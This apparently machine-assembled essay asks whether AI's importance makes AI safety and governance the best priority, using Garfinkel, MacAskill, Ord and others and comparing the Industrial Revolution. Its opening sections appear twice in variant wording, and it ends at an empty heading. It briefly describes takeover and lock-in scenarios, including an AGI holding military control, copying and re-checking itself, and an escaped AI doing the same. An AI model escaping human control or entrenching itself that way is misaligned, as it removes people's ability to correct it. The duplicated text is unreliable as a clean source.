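# Does the importance of AI make AI safety and governance work the best priority? The argument tested on AI and other emerging technologies

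## The argument from importance to priority, and the premises it needs

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems do what people intend and not cause severe harm. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how companies and governments build and use AI. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where a given amount of money or labour does the most good, has led donors to fund both fields and people to change careers to work in them.

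Much of that movement of people and money started from a belief about how important AI is. Many effective altruists expect transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their AI timelines, or estimates of when it will arrive, vary, but some think it may take only a decade. These expectations can easily lead to the conclusion that AI safety and governance are the best things to work on. That conclusion may be right, but it needs further premises, because how much a technology will change the world doesn't by itself determine how much good a person's next year of work will do.

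The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to an effective altruism conference in London, laid the reasoning out like this:

1. The future matters most, so an effect that carries forward to later generations usually counts for more than one that touches only the present.
2. Technology is likely to make the future very different from today.
3. Among the technologies that could do so, AI stands out.

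The argument's conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to gain leverage over the future. The argument's first premise is a form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, when we decide what to do now.

Garfinkel found all three premises plausible and still rejected the inference. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to name anything an individual could have done early in their development, say in England in 1780, that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. A longtermist needs leverage, which is how much a given effort now can change the long-run outcome in a direction that people know to be better. Importance is perhaps necessary for leverage, since nobody can change the long run by working on something that doesn't affect it. But it is not sufficient, because all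 three premises could be true of a technology that nobody can steer.

People who work on AI safety have made the same complaint about their own side's arguments. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris (2020) recalled being persuaded as a teenager by the argument that powerful AI would change everything and that nobody knew how to control it. He noticed only later how many steps this left out. If AI were 500 years away and nanotechnology or brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a particular brain) were 20 years away, AI safety would be the wrong thing to work on, however transformative AI might eventually be. He advised writing down every step and putting a question mark wherever the answer is missing.

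### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel went on to look at three more specific ways in which work on AI might have leverage after all.

One risk is instability, because countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and this could make a war between great powers or a permanently damaging collapse more likely. Power may shift between states, new weapons may favour the attacker or make accidental escalation easier, and governments may misread one another while the technology is changing fast. Garfinkel thought these worries were plausible but so under-researched that nobody knew how worried to be. He also made a point he admitted was callous, that a mid-sized war might leave little trace after many generations, so instability must meet a high bar to be a priority for a strict longtermist. In a later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*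 (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he pointed out that someone set on preventing such a war might do better to work on hypersonic missiles or on relations between the United States and China.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, becomes very hard to reverse. The US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have shaped politics for generations, and decisions about the design or control of AI might last even longer. Garfinkel's objection was mostly historical. Apart from the major religions, few choices have lasted even hundreds of years, and people could have told beforehand which choice was the good one in even fewer cases. It is hard to know what to lock in when so much else is about to change. He also doubted that anyone would make truly irreversible decisions about AI soon.

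The third route is through accidents, and it had done the most to draw people into the field. Engineers already find it hard to guarantee how AI systems will behave, and as the systems become more powerful, their failures may become more serious, to the point of risking human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects (an existential risk). Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays made one such scenario familiar. In it, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else, its makers give it a simple goal such as producing paperclips, and it pursues that goal with disastrous results for everyone.

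Garfinkel objected that very little writing supported this scenario, that almost nobody had criticised that writing in detail, and that most of it predated the rise of deep learning. He doubted that one system would make sudden leaps. He also thought the scenario had the order of events backwards, since machine learning researchers shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming capable, rather than giving it a goal afterwards. And he did not find it obvious that the subtlety of human preferences is such an obstacle, because machines learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down the rules.

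He still ranked AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas". His argument was modest and comparative. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, so he thought even a plausible path to it was worth a good deal, and he guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI with very long-term effects in mind. Lempel and colleagues report that by 2020 the probability he gave to existential accidents had fallen roughly tenfold. He would happily encourage a machine learning researcher with longtermist interests to take up safety, but he would not urge someone drawn to biology and pandemic risk to switch.

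Some of this is now out of date. The field has grown to a few thousand people, by one estimate. Garfinkel took seriously the fact that many AI researchers found the accident scenario implausible when they encountered it. But in a later survey of nearly 3,000 AI researchers by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI. The reasons people give have also changed. Fewer of them involve a machine that misunderstands a simple instruction, and more involve capable agents with goals of their own, or small groups that use AI to seize power. Garfinkel had warned of "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, and suggested treating it as a sign of possible motivated reasoning. It could equally be a sign that people learned as the technology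 took shape, and the only way to tell is to examine the newer arguments directly.

### The affirmative case

The boldest of them is that no future is neutral with respect to AI. A superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, may kill everyone if its aims conflict with ours. If it shares our aims, it can speed up the growth of whatever we value, such as knowledge, wealth or happy lives, and a small early change in a growth rate compounds into an enormous difference later. Longtermists therefore have a stake in how AI goes, almost regardless of what they value. Defenders of this view reject spreading effort across several causes because they think the returns to AI work are so high that it would remain the best option even after a long run of diminishing returns. They concede that the argument would be weaker if another near-term extinction risk were nearly as large.

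This strengthens the original argument in one respect, because it describes a future that could go very well or very badly. That would have been hard to say of steel. But the claim about returns is an extra premise that doesn't follow from the size of the stakes. Some defenders also count fundraising, political careers and even fiction about AI as AI work, but a broader category gives people less guidance on what to do.

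A fuller version comes from an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* argues in five steps:

1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields.
2. That could set off the next radical transformation of society.
3. The transformation could be extremely fast, especially if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.
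4. A rapid transformation would bring major challenges, existential risks among them.
5. Work on those challenges is tractable but neglected.

Every step before the last concerns how much is at stake. Only the last step moves from importance to priority, and it gets the least support. To show that the field is neglected, Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, compares the few thousand people working in it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single conservation charity, The Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Companies under commercial pressure and politicians facing elections can't be counted on to fill the gap. The main reason given for tractability is that humans are choosing to design and deploy these systems and so have some influence over how things go. The same was true of steam engines.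 It shows that a technology's course depends on what people do, but leaves open whether a few more people with good intentions could alter it.

Qureshi also replies to doubts about the speed of change by arguing that even a 10% chance of a rapid transformation would be worth preparing for, given the stakes. That is a good answer to someone who thinks the transformation unlikely, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who expects it and doubts that preparation would help.

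The argument can be made without longtermism, because a catastrophe that AI might cause within a few decades would harm most people now alive. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Qureshi cites, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) put it at 0.38%. Even the lower figure is alarming for an event that would kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, a programme that cut the near-term chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

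This version seems to me the hardest to dismiss. It also protects part of the case from the problem of instability, because a war whose effects on history would fade within 500 years still kills people who are alive today. But it depends more on timelines, since a disaster in 2095 would mostly affect people not yet born. The thousandth of a percentage point in the calculation is also invented, and whether any real programme achieves it is again a question of leverage.

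## The argument from importance to priority, and the premises it needs

AI safety research is technical work to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and not cause severe harm. AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how companies and governments build and use AI. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where a given amount of money or labour does the most good, has led people to donate to both fields and change careers to work in them.

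Much of that movement of people and money started from a belief about how important AI is. Many effective altruists expect transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their AI timelines, or estimates of how long it will take to arrive, vary, but some think it may take only a decade. AI safety and governance may be the best things to work on, but that doesn't follow from AI's importance alone. The argument also needs premises that connect how much a technology will change the world to how much good a person's next year of work will do.

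The Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to an effective altruism conference in London, laid the reasoning out like this:

1. The future matters most, so an effect that carries forward to later generations usually counts for more than one that touches only the present.
2. Technology is likely to make the future very different from today.
3. Among the technologies that could do so, AI stands out.

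The argument's conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to influence the future. Its first premise is a form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should count heavily, or most, in deciding what to do now.

Garfinkel found all three premises plausible but rejected the inference. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, yet it is hard to name anything an individual could have done early in their development (as an Englishman in 1780, say) that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. A longtermist needs leverage, which is how much a given effort now can change the long-run outcome in a direction that people know to be better. Importance is perhaps necessary for leverage, since nobody can change the long run by working on something that has no lasting effect, but it is not sufficient, because all three premises could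 be true of a technology that nobody can steer.

Shlegeris (2020), who worked on AI safety, made the same complaint about his own side's arguments in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. As a teenager, he was persuaded by the argument that powerful AI would change everything and that nobody knew how to control it, and he saw only later how many steps it left out. For example, if AI were 500 years away and nanotechnology or brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a particular brain) were 20 years away, AI safety would be the wrong thing to work on, however transformative AI eventually became. He advised writing down every step, with a question mark wherever the answer is missing.

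### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel went on to look at three more specific ways in which work on AI might have leverage after all.

One risk is instability. Countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and this could raise the risk of a war between great powers or of a collapse that does permanent damage. Power may shift between states, new weapons may favour the attacker or make accidental escalation easier, and governments may misread one another while the technology is changing fast. Garfinkel thought these worries plausible but badly under-researched, so nobody knew how worried to be. He also argued, in a point he admitted was callous, that a mid-sized war might leave little trace after many generations, so a strict longtermist would set a high bar for prioritising this risk. In a later interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*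 (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he pointed out that someone set on preventing a great-power war might do better to work on hypersonic missiles or on relations between the United States and China.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, becomes very hard to reverse. The US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have shaped politics for generations, and decisions about the design or control of AI might last even longer. Garfinkel's objection to this argument was mostly historical. Apart from the major religions, few choices have lasted even hundreds of years, and in fewer cases still could people have known beforehand which choice was good. It is hard to know what to lock in when everything around it is about to change. He also doubted that anyone would make truly irreversible decisions about AI soon.

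The remaining route is through accidents, the concern that first drew Garfinkel to the subject. Engineers already find it hard to guarantee how AI systems will behave, and failures may become more severe as the systems become more powerful. At the extreme, they may pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays popularized a scenario in which a single system quickly becomes far more capable than everything else, its makers give it a simple goal such as producing paperclips, and its pursuit of that goal is disastrous for everyone.

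Garfinkel objected that very little writing supported this scenario, that almost nobody had criticised that writing in detail, and that most of it predated the rise of deep learning. He doubted that a single system would make sudden leaps. He also argued that machine learning researchers shape a system's behaviour while it is becoming capable, whereas the scenario has them give a goal to a system that is already capable. Nor was it obvious to him that the subtlety of human preferences is such an obstacle, since machines learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters even though nobody can write down the rules.

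After all this he still ranked AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas". His argument was modest and comparative. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of long-term impact, so he considered even a plausible path to it valuable, and he guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on AI with very long-term effects in mind. By 2020 his credence in existential accidents had fallen roughly tenfold, as he told Lempel and colleagues, and his advice depended on who was asking. He would happily encourage a machine learning researcher with longtermist interests to work on safety, but he would not urge someone drawn to biology and pandemic risk to switch.

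Some of this is now out of date. By one estimate, a few thousand people now work in the field. Garfinkel took seriously the fact that many AI researchers found the accident scenario implausible when they encountered it, but Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, later surveyed nearly 3,000 of them, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI at 5% or more. The arguments also now focus less on a machine that misunderstands a simple instruction, and more on capable agents with goals of their own or on small groups that use AI to seize power. Garfinkel had warned of "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, and he thought it could be a symptom of motivated reasoning. It could equally happen because people learn more about a technology as it develops, so the newer arguments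 have to be judged on their own merits.

### The affirmative case

The boldest of them holds that no future is neutral with respect to AI. A superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, may kill everyone if its aims conflict with human ones. If it shares human aims, it can speed up the growth of whatever people value, such as knowledge, wealth or happy lives, and a small early change in a growth rate compounds into an enormous difference later. Almost any longtermist therefore has a stake in how AI goes. Defenders of this view reject spreading effort across several causes, because they think the returns to AI work are so high that it would remain the best option even after those returns had diminished for a long time. They concede that the argument would weaken if some other near-term extinction risk were nearly as large as the risk from AI.

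This strengthens the original argument in one respect, because it describes a future that could go very well or very badly, which would have been hard to say of steel. But the claim about returns is an extra premise that the size of the stakes doesn't establish. Some defenders also count fundraising, political careers and even fiction about AI as AI work, which makes the category broader and so less useful for deciding what to do.

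A fuller version comes from an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* argues in five steps:

1. AI could replace human labour in some of the most economically valuable fields.
2. That could set off the next radical transformation of society.
3. The transformation could be extremely fast, especially if AI systems take over the work of improving AI.
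4. A rapid transformation would bring major challenges, existential risks among them.
5. Work on those challenges is tractable but neglected.

The earlier steps concern only how much is at stake, so the last step must show that the importance of AI makes this work a priority. On neglect, Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (the author's own reading of the article), compares the few thousand people in the field with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single conservation charity, The Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Companies under commercial pressure and politicians facing elections have weak incentives to fill the gap. The case for tractability is thinner. The main reason given is that humans are choosing to design and deploy these systems, and so have some influence over how things go. The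 same was true of steam engines. This reason shows that a technology's course depends on what people do, but leaves open whether a few thousand more people with good intentions could alter it.

Qureshi also responds to doubts about the speed of change, arguing that even a 10% chance of a rapid transformation would be worth preparing for, given the stakes. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the transformation is unlikely, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who expects the transformation and doubts that preparation would help.

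One can make the argument without longtermism. If AI might cause a catastrophe within a few decades, the victims would include most people now alive, which is reason enough to care without a theory about future generations. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Qureshi cites, AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) put it at 0.38%. Even the lower figure is alarming for an event that would kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, a programme that cut the near-term chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

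This version is probably the hardest to dismiss. It also preserves part of the case from instability, since a war whose effects would be gone in 500 years would still kill people alive today. But it depends more on timelines, because a disaster in 2095 would mostly harm people not yet born. The thousandth of a percentage point in the calculation is also an invented figure, and whether any real programme achieves it is again the question of leverage.

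### What a future dominated by AI leaves open

Even if the stakes are high and people can influence them, it does not follow that AI safety or AI governance work is the best priority. Magnus Vinding, a writer concerned with reducing suffering, argued in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* (2022) that "a future dominated by AI" could describe a huge range of futures. The dominant AI might be machine learning software, emulated brains, or humans who had gradually upgraded themselves until little of their intelligence was biological. It might govern as an elected government does, or with no limits except those of physics.

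Such a future could emerge over many decades or even centuries, and values could still lock in along the way. Vinding doubts that the stakes are higher in fast scenarios, which would be a reason to focus on them, and he suspects that careful work is more likely to succeed when there is time for it. Fast development could also be spread across a whole economy of machines, with no single system in charge. Trying to shape one all-powerful system could be a very effective way to influence the future if someone could identify that system beforehand, but it would be a bad bet if they picked the wrong one. In an earlier critique, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that people slide from the claim that they should shape the long-term future to the much narrower claim that they should shape a handful of AI systems.

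Vinding's alternatives fall into two groups. People can build flexible resources, such as money and a larger movement, and spend them later when they know more. Or they can work on the general values, institutions, diplomatic relations and collective knowledge that will be in place when AI arrives. Laws and norms affect many agents at once, so they could matter even if power stays dispersed. He claims only that these routes are among the most promising, and does not call direct work on AI a mistake.

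The conceptual point seems right, but his forecast that rapid change was unlikely now looks weaker. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the best AI systems went from little better than guessing in mid-2023 to beating human experts by early 2025. If transformative AI is close, money saved for later may come too late, and institutions are slow to reform. His alternatives also face Garfinkel's objection to AI work, since anyone trying to improve humanity's values needs to know which values will serve it well in a world nobody has seen.

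### From stakes to marginal value

Comparing these options means asking about marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or labour as opposed to the average unit. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, which the framework calls solvability, is how far extra work reduces the problem. Neglectedness is how little work it already gets. With suitable units they multiply, and the middle terms cancel:

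good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Neglectedness earns its place because people tend to take the best opportunities first. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. The next dollar's value is then proportional to the scale divided by what others already spend. Take two imaginary problems:

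| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Current yearly spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 10% | 10% |
| Good done by the next $1 million | about 14 units | about 1.4 units |

Problem B has ten times the stakes and a hundred times the resources, so it offers a tenth of the marginal value. It would match Problem A only if doubling its budget solved the entire problem. The same arithmetic applies to Garfinkel's reason for ranking AI highly. If a field grows from 100 people to 3,000 and nothing else changes, the next person does a thirtieth as much good. Other things have changed, and someone who now thinks the risk is larger or the work more productive can rank AI first again, but they have to state that premise.

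*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay from 2022, argues that differences in tractability rarely outweigh these other considerations. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get equally far, and few solvable problems are that hard. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such opportunities are rare.

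The argument assumes that benefits grow with the logarithm of total effort. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt derived this relationship by modelling a field as many separate problems whose difficulty varies by several orders of magnitude and is largely unrelated to their usefulness. If workers take the easy problems first, each doubling of total effort solves another set of problems and adds roughly the same benefit. In a companion essay, he linked the same mechanism to the steeply rising resources needed for each new drug approval.

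The picture fails in ways that matter for new technologies. Some tasks have linear returns. Hauling away a heap of rubbish, for example, costs about as much per load at the end as at the start. Other tasks have a threshold. One commenter on the tractability essay observed that when COVID-19 appeared, going from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed a vaccine, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly could. Nobody has a plan for achieving teleportation, and a thousandfold increase in the budget might achieve nothing. Cotton-Barratt himself warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than the rest. AI safety is a young field and may depend on one or two ideas, so the formula is least reliable there. Early funding can also be worth more than its direct results if it attracts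 later funding.

### Six questions

The formula also assumes that extra effort pushes in the right direction, and it ignores timing. Its "scale" term combines considerations that *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates. The paper divides the value of a state of affairs into its significance (average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts), then adds its contingency (how far that value depends on a particular choice). A technology's outcome can be significant and persistent even if it would have happened anyway.

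Six questions cover what the original argument leaves out, and they can be put to any technology, past or future.

1. Could the outcome go either way and last? A transformation that was bound to take one form offers nothing to influence, and an effect that washes out in a decade offers a longtermist very little.

2. Can people now change it? An outcome may be open and still lie beyond the reach of the people who care about it, because the decisions belong to others or because competition punishes anyone who holds back.

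3. Do they know which change is better? Effort without this knowledge is as likely to do harm as good. Garfinkel's doubts about lock-in were largely of this kind.

4. Is now the time? An ancient Greek who studied electric eels could have done nothing for the electrification of the nineteenth century, to borrow an example from Garfinkel's 2020 interview. Early work has points in its favour too, since few people are doing it and it can frame an issue before the issue becomes political.

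5. How much is already done? The count should include people who reduce the problem for other reasons, such as profit. Researchers often measure a field in full-time equivalents, one of which is the labour of one person working full time.

6. Would the effort do more elsewhere? The answer depends on the rival causes and on the person. 80,000 Hours reckons that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so a biologist's best problem and a programmer's may differ even if they agree about everything else.

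## The Industrial Revolution: enormous effects that few people could steer

By 1780 Britain had a few water-powered cotton mills, and James Watt's improved steam engine had been in use for about four years. Garfinkel doubted that an Englishman of that year could have done much to make the Industrial Revolution go well. Even a rich Englishman who cared about distant generations and somehow knew that machines would transform the world would still have needed to find something to do with good effects that he could foresee and that would last to the present day.

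### What he could have tried

Factory law is the obvious candidate for a way to steer the Industrial Revolution. Parliament limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, but almost nobody enforced the limit. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and created paid inspectors. Anyone could foresee that this would be good for the children, but its long-run effect is much less clear. Prussia passed a child labour law in 1839 and France in 1841, which suggests that countries with factories eventually pass factory laws and that campaigners mainly make this happen sooner. However, later countries could copy Britain, which weakens this evidence. There were also very few mills to regulate in 1780.

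Patents gave more control over the technology itself. In 1775 Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, so one partnership, Boulton and Watt, could decide who used the best engine in the country. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that this held back rival inventors, but George Selgin and John Turner dispute it. Economists still disagree about whether the patent helped, even with two centuries of hindsight, so our Englishman had little hope of knowing.

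The abolition of slavery is a much better answer. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee against the slave trade in London in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire. Some people in 1780 already knew which outcome was better, few were working toward it, and the change has lasted. Historians dispute whether abolition would have happened anyway.

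The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the abolition of slavery might not have happened. He draws on Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006), which traces the British campaign to particular circumstances, above all the American War of Independence, which made opposition to slavery a way for Britons to recover a sense of national virtue. By contrast, Eric Williams had argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abandoned slavery as the West Indian plantations declined and industrial capitalism stopped needing them, so the campaigners were pressing for a change that was already under way. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. The Netherlands, a rich commercial country, had hardly any popular movement against slavery and kept it in its Caribbean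 colonies until 1863.

Drescher's evidence seriously weakens the simple economic story. It doesn't show that slavery would have survived to the present without the campaign, because revolts like the one in Haiti or a later reform movement might have ended it. The campaign very probably made slavery end sooner, and a delay of decades would have meant misery for millions of people. It is still unclear whether the campaign changed the eventual outcome.

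Even if MacAskill is right, abolition is an awkward example for anyone who argues that a technology's importance is a reason to work on it. Industry did make abolition more important, because demand from cotton mills helped drive the number of people enslaved in the United States from about 700,000 in 1790 to about four million in 1860. But someone who had foreseen this should have joined the abolitionists, and had no special reason to work on engines.

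The same goes for the other strong candidate of the period, the founding of the United States. John Adams, later its second president, predicted that the new American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years". He at least knew that his choices would have lasting consequences. But the constitution of 1787 also protected slavery, so lasting influence was not necessarily good.

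### Is the present unusually influential?

Our Englishman could also have left his money to someone better placed to use it. At a real return of 5% a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) uses this figure to argue that altruists with long horizons should generally invest, unless their own time offers unusually good opportunities. Benjamin Franklin tried something similar. In 1790 he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend to young tradesmen, with the last of it to be spent after two centuries. By 1990, after earlier withdrawals, Boston's fund held roughly $5 million and Philadelphia's $2 million. That is a good return, but far short of 17,000-fold even before adjusting for inflation.

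The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be the most decisive ever. MacAskill makes the idea precise by defining a person's influence as the expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Influence on this definition depends partly on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of history, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential.

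MacAskill's main argument is about prior probability, the credence you should have before looking at the evidence. In a population of *n* people, your prior chance of being among the *m* most influential is *m*/*n*. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be still to come, and your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to favour the claim by a factor of about ten million. A well-run medical trial with a p-value of 0.05 provides a factor of about 3. The arguments that this century is decisive are informal and mostly concern events that haven't happened.

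He also finds the claim suspicious. People who conclude that they live at the most important moment ever should doubt their reasoning, just as you should doubt that a pack was shuffled if the cards are dealt in perfect order. MacAskill cites Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because this was the "one moment in ten thousand ages". In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he lists exaggerated fears about trains, bicycles and horse manure, though he calls these anecdotes and wants the question studied properly. Li Si is an odd example to use as a warning, because the idea of a unified Chinese empire lasted two thousand years, even though the Qin dynasty fell within about fifteen.

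Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, replied to the 2019 version that the prior is wrong. An early extinction or lock-in prevents any later one, so the chance that the decisive event falls in a given century should decline over time. Suppose every century carries the same unknown chance of such an event. By Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* centuries without one, the chance in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. A variant he likes better halves both probabilities. Fairly ordinary evidence could then push the probability above 10%.

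MacAskill answered that Ord had changed the question from whether *I* am among the most influential people to whether a decisive event will happen soon. Nobody alive might be able to affect such an event. He also pointed out that the same rule would give the first human a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord conceded that his prior, in its simplest form, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event would not have happened already. But he had a good objection to MacAskill's method, which leaves almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in in the next century, even after someone has looked at the evidence. It is strange to conclude that from a count of people who may never exist.

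Mogensen (2022) argues in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity survives to fill the galaxy, whereas Parfit called the period decisive because humanity might not survive. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that alone gives each of them a prior chance of about 1 in 77,000 of being among the million most influential people from now on. This is still small, but at least thirteen orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion.

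A prior that changes this much when someone rewords the question can't settle what to work on. That also requires evidence about the technology. The prior is still a reason to distrust the feeling of living at a special time, and people in AI safety should take that reason seriously.

### Knowledge and crowding

MacAskill also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches, thought straw produced mice, and accepted slavery as natural. We would rather that person had passed resources on to us than spent them trying to improve the long run. Knowledge will keep growing, so our successors will probably want the same from us.

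Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked on existential risk, replied that other things change along with knowledge. Fields become more crowded, and each person's share of the world's resources shrinks as the population grows. Alan Turing and John von Neumann discussed the possibility of very capable machines at the beginning of computer science, and scientists already feared engineered plagues in the early twentieth century. Shulman thinks an altruist in 1960 could quite plausibly have done more about extinction risk than one today. MacAskill had written that even someone in 1990 knew too little to act well, but he later called that claim too strong and probably wrong.

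Shulman would have advised even an altruist in 1600 to build a movement and support the growth of science and the Enlightenment. MacAskill doubts that anyone then could have known this would help. By 1780 that was easier to judge, but many more people were already doing this work.

MacAskill considers rapid economic growth the strongest argument that the present is special. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be brief, and a civilisation that is inventing things quickly is more likely to come upon a decisive invention. This is a good argument, but the period of rapid growth began around 1780 and might last several centuries. Our Englishman could have concluded from it that his time was special, but it would not have given him anything to do about it.

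### Why AI might be different from steam

MacAskill later became more optimistic about lasting influence. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, and he attributes most of that to things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The main reason is that AI could remove the obstacles that have always stopped people from permanently setting the future's course. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and new inventions or foreign rivals overturn what they built.

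The central argument comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in once a moment has passed after which far fewer outcomes remain likely, so a locked-in society may still change in other ways. AGI here means AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. As MacAskill retells the argument, a dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely could do the following:

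1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give it control of the police and the military, or build their machines to obey the same rules.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no single disaster destroys the system.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same aims.

This would be like summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court had to interpret the US Constitution. Two powers could enforce a treaty the same way.

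This is a strong argument about what is possible, because people can copy software exactly, unlike a factory owner's intentions. But the procedure assumes that engineers can give a system a precise goal and verify that they succeeded, which AI safety researchers don't yet know how to do. If the engineers fail, lock-in remains a danger, because an AI that had escaped human control could copy and check itself in the same way.

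Whether anyone will do it is more speculative. MacAskill points to the many rulers who have tried to eliminate rival beliefs, such as Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people. These cases show convincingly that the motive exists. He also argues that a government needn't be able to secure permanent power at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. But this would still require one group to get far enough ahead, or defence to be so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge whoever held power. MacAskill thinks an explosion in AI capabilities would probably produce a dominant country or alliance. That is a forecast about politics during an unprecedented event, so it deserves much less confidence than the claim that software can be copied.

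People also point out that only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, so a reformer has few people to persuade. On its own, this is the weakest of the reasons. In 1780 a single partnership controlled the best steam engine, yet it could not steer industrialisation. Most early cotton mills ran on water, older engines stayed in use, and the patent expired in 1800. Having few developers helps only if others can't catch up or do without them, and if the developers, or a government able to compel them, are willing to act. The small number of developers matters much more when combined with lock-in, because a brief lead might then be enough.

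Garfinkel's doubt about what to lock in remains. If the British Parliament of 1780 had owned such a machine, it might well have preserved slavery and a vote restricted to a small minority of men. MacAskill worries that people today could make a similar mistake by designing their successors, human or artificial, to share current moral views, which would stop new generations from correcting old ones. He notes that even judging an AI takeover to be bad for the long run requires comparing values, because the AI would probably go on to build its own civilisation.

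Someone unsure of their values still has a reason to prevent any early lock-in, since people can correct mistakes while the world remains open to change. That is more guidance than the Englishman of 1780 had about steam, but it is still far from a plan. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) sets out concrete proposals, but MacAskill calls them only potential actions that nobody has vetted deeply.

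## The atomic bomb: scientists who foresaw a technology and tried to control it

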